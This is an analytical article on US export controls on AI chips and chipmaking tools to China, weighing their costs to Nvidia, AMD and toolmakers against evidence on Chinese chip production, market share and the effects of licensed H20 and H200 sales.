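| Company | Period | China's share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Year to January 2026 | 9% |
| AMD | 2024 | 24% |
| Applied Materials | Year to October 2025 | 30% |
| ASML | 2025 | 29–33% |
| Tokyo Electron | Year to March 2026 | 34% |

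The toolmakers' early forecasts of losses were unreliable. In October 2022 Lam Research said the new American controls would cost it $2 billion to $2.5 billion in 2023. It did lose sales to advanced Chinese factories, but China's share of its revenue rose from 26% in the year to June 2023 to 42% a year later. The controls eventually reduced Chinese spending on tools, but at first they shifted it to tools for older kinds of chips, which the rules still allowed. Many Chinese factories were probably also stockpiling in case the rules changed.

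The Match Act would reduce that cushion by covering older machines and their maintenance. ASML's finance chief said a full servicing ban could cost the company 14–15% of its revenue, a far larger share than Nvidia gave up when it stopped its licensed sales.

### Studies of American suppliers

The best-known statistical study, *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), is not limited to AI chips. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper examines what happened to American suppliers' customer relationships, share prices and business results after controls barred these companies from selling certain advanced technologies to selected Chinese firms.

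The suppliers stopped selling to the restricted firms, as Washington intended, but Crosignani and colleagues found that the suppliers struggled to find new customers at home or in friendly countries. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that the controls did not target. Fear of breaking the rules helps explain this, since an unrestricted customer might pass the goods to a restricted one. The affected suppliers became less profitable and employed fewer people.

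Their combined loss of market value was $130 billion. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg give the average as $857 million for each affected supplier, which implies about 150 cases. The $130 billion is a fall in what investors thought the companies were worth, not lost sales. It reflects expected profits over many years and may include fears of Chinese retaliation or stricter future rules.

Crosignani and colleagues call the losses collateral damage to the companies whose technology the government wants to protect. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* relies on their paper for its claim that affected American chip companies are not finding new buyers. Nvidia's results since then are a clear exception. American cloud providers will buy almost any advanced AI chip, whereas a company that makes a specialised component for one Chinese customer may have nobody else to sell it to. The paper's average is therefore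 a poor estimate of what the AI chip rules cost Nvidia, though it may be a better estimate for smaller suppliers.

Critics of the controls fear that lost Chinese revenue will leave American companies with less to spend on new products. Nvidia's research and development spending fell from 9.2% of revenue in the quarter to July 2025 to 7.4% a year later, but because revenue had doubled, the amount rose from about $4.3 billion to $7.1 billion. The concern is more serious for AMD or a toolmaker without that growth.

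CSIS's *Back & Forth 5* replies to Marco Macchiavelli, who co-wrote the paper, by arguing that a company's position relative to its rivals matters more than its lost sales. On this view, losing a sale to Huawei does less harm than having a foreign competitor make the sale and help China reach the frontier sooner. The argument is reasonable for AI chips, where few foreign companies could replace Nvidia. It is weaker for chipmaking tools, because Dutch and Japanese companies can still do some work in China that American law forbids their American competitors to do.

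CEPA, a Washington think tank, cites a study of American controls on dual-use technology between 2007 and 2019, which found that Chinese technology manufacturers responded with more high-quality innovations. CEPA concludes from this and the New York Fed's result that the controls are backfiring. But the study ends before the AI chip rules began, and most of the controls it covers left companies free to buy the machines they needed to develop substitutes. A Chinese company can invent a better component and still be unable to make advanced chips in volume without EUV lithography. The work by Jin and colleagues on open models covers the period after October 2022, but it concerns software and research topics and does not establish whether the controls caused the changes.

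### A large share of a small market

Chinese chipmakers' share of their home market has risen quickly. Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share in China had fallen from almost 95% to about 50% in four years. IDC put Nvidia's share for all of 2025 at 55% and Chinese makers' share at 41%. In August 2026 TrendForce forecast that domestic chips would take nearly 90% of the high-end market that year.

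A share can rise without any increase in production:

domestic share = domestic chips ÷ (domestic chips + imported chips)

IDC's figures imply that Chinese companies supplied about 1.64 million of the 4 million AI cards sold in China in 2025. If they had supplied the same number in 2026 while imports fell from 2.36 million to 182,000, the domestic share would have risen from 41% to 90%, and Chinese customers would have had less than half as many new cards.

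Chinese production has grown. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from about 800,000 the year before. But part of the apparent jump from 41% to 90% arises because IDC and TrendForce define the market differently and count different products. Chinese production also remains small compared with America's. IFP estimated in December 2025 that China would make 1% to 4% as much AI computing power as the United States in 2025 and only 1% to 2% in 2026. Later estimates of Huawei's output are higher, though still below 4% of Nvidia's.

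Market share also leaves out smuggled and rented chips. ChinaTalk's April 2026 estimate includes them and puts Chinese-made chips at only about a third of the computing power available to China's developers.

### Did the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Export controls on finished chips give Chinese chipmakers more customers, but controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and chipmaking tools limit how much they can produce. The controls have sped up the industry's growth only if the extra demand has led to more production than these shortages have prevented. Huawei's rising sales don't show this, because Huawei might have sold just as many chips in an equally fast-growing market without controls.

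Defenders of the controls also need to show either that China would have built the same factories anyway, or that the controls on tools and memory have held back more production than the loss of imports has encouraged.

China already wanted its own chips before October 2022. In 2015 its Made in China 2025 plan called for domestic suppliers to provide 40% of core components and materials by 2020 and 70% by 2025. Jin and colleagues note that the five-year plans covering 2016 to 2025 made technological self-reliance a national priority. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018, the year before the United States put the company on the Entity List. The second round of the state's main chip fund, in 2019, was 47% larger than the first, in 2014, and the third, in 2024, was 69% larger than the second. The faster growth is consistent with an existing plan becoming somewhat more urgent.

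These dates don't fully separate China's own ambitions from its reaction to American controls. Washington cut off the telecoms company ZTE from American technology in 2018 and began restricting Huawei in 2019, so Beijing already had reason to worry about depending on that technology when it wrote its plan for 2021 to 2025. Those earlier controls may have strengthened the policies that people now cite as evidence that China needed no encouragement to develop its own chips.

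Chinese chipmakers had previously lacked customers. Revenue at the chip designer Cambricon rose from 65 million yuan in the first half of 2024 to 2.88 billion yuan (about $400 million) in the first half of 2025. It is unclear how much of this growth the export controls caused. Washington's halt on H20 sales cannot have started it, because Cambricon's revenue had already reached 1.1 billion yuan in the first three months of 2025, before the halt. The tighter limits of October 2023 may have contributed, as may Beijing's encouragement and better products. The growth also coincided with a worldwide rush to buy AI hardware.

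The controls, together with Beijing's own restrictions on foreign chips, probably helped Chinese chipmakers win customers sooner. The evidence that the controls have increased total production is much weaker. Huawei was still short of chips to sell in September 2026, so it would have gained more from another source of memory than from another customer.

The extra revenue could still matter later. Nvidia says in its filing for the quarter to July 2026 that its exclusion from China has helped competitors build larger groups of customers and developers, which they can use to challenge it worldwide. Companies tend to describe such risks broadly in filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Nvidia was also lobbying against the controls. But the mechanism is plausible, because engineers who adapt their programs to Huawei's chips today will find it easier to buy them again in 2028,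 even if Nvidia is allowed back.

### When Nvidia could sell again

If American sales hold back Chinese chipmakers, purchases of domestic chips should fall, or grow more slowly, when American chips return to the market. The US government reopened sales of the H20 in August 2025 and the H200 in early 2026. No published study has measured how either decision affected orders for domestic chips.

Nvidia's licensed H20 sales were too small to show whether they displaced Huawei cards. At a typical reported price of about $12,000 per chip, the $60 million of sales would amount to some 5,000 chips. IDC counted 812,000 Huawei cards shipped in China in 2025. Even if every H20 had replaced a Huawei card, Huawei's shipments would have fallen by less than 1%.

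Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that several large Chinese internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China. It also says that Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales included other Hopper chips, and that Nvidia did not disclose how much came from the H200.

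The reports are hard to reconcile. Licensed sales were below $0.9 billion in the quarter to July and $2.4 billion in the next, or at most $3.3 billion in total. At that total, 600,000 H200s would have cost about $5,500 each, a small fraction of their normal price. Either the reported number of chips in Hong Kong is too high, or most of them were not among the licensed sales Nvidia had recorded.

Meanwhile, the price of Huawei's 950DT rose, and the company said it could not make enough chips. This supports IFP's argument that American chips would add to China's supply instead of replacing domestic ones, at least while Chinese factories can't meet demand. But IFP wrongly expected Chinese companies to buy H200s in large numbers. It reasoned that Beijing had not restricted them, but Beijing then did.

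Beijing's decision to keep out Nvidia's H200s is evidence for the other side. If the chips could only add to China's computing power, officials had little commercial reason to block them. They evidently feared that companies would choose Nvidia over domestic chips, either immediately or once Huawei had more to sell. Security concerns and a desire for bargaining power may also have influenced them, so the decision doesn't show that the fear was correct.

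The chips in Hong Kong could still provide a better test. If there really are 600,000 of them, they have about two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. If Beijing lets them in, researchers could compare later orders for Huawei chips from companies that received H200s with orders from companies that did not. A fall in orders among the recipients would support the case for selling older chips. If the recipients kept buying every Huawei chip they could get, the H200s would have added to China's computing power without reducing demand for Huawei's chips.
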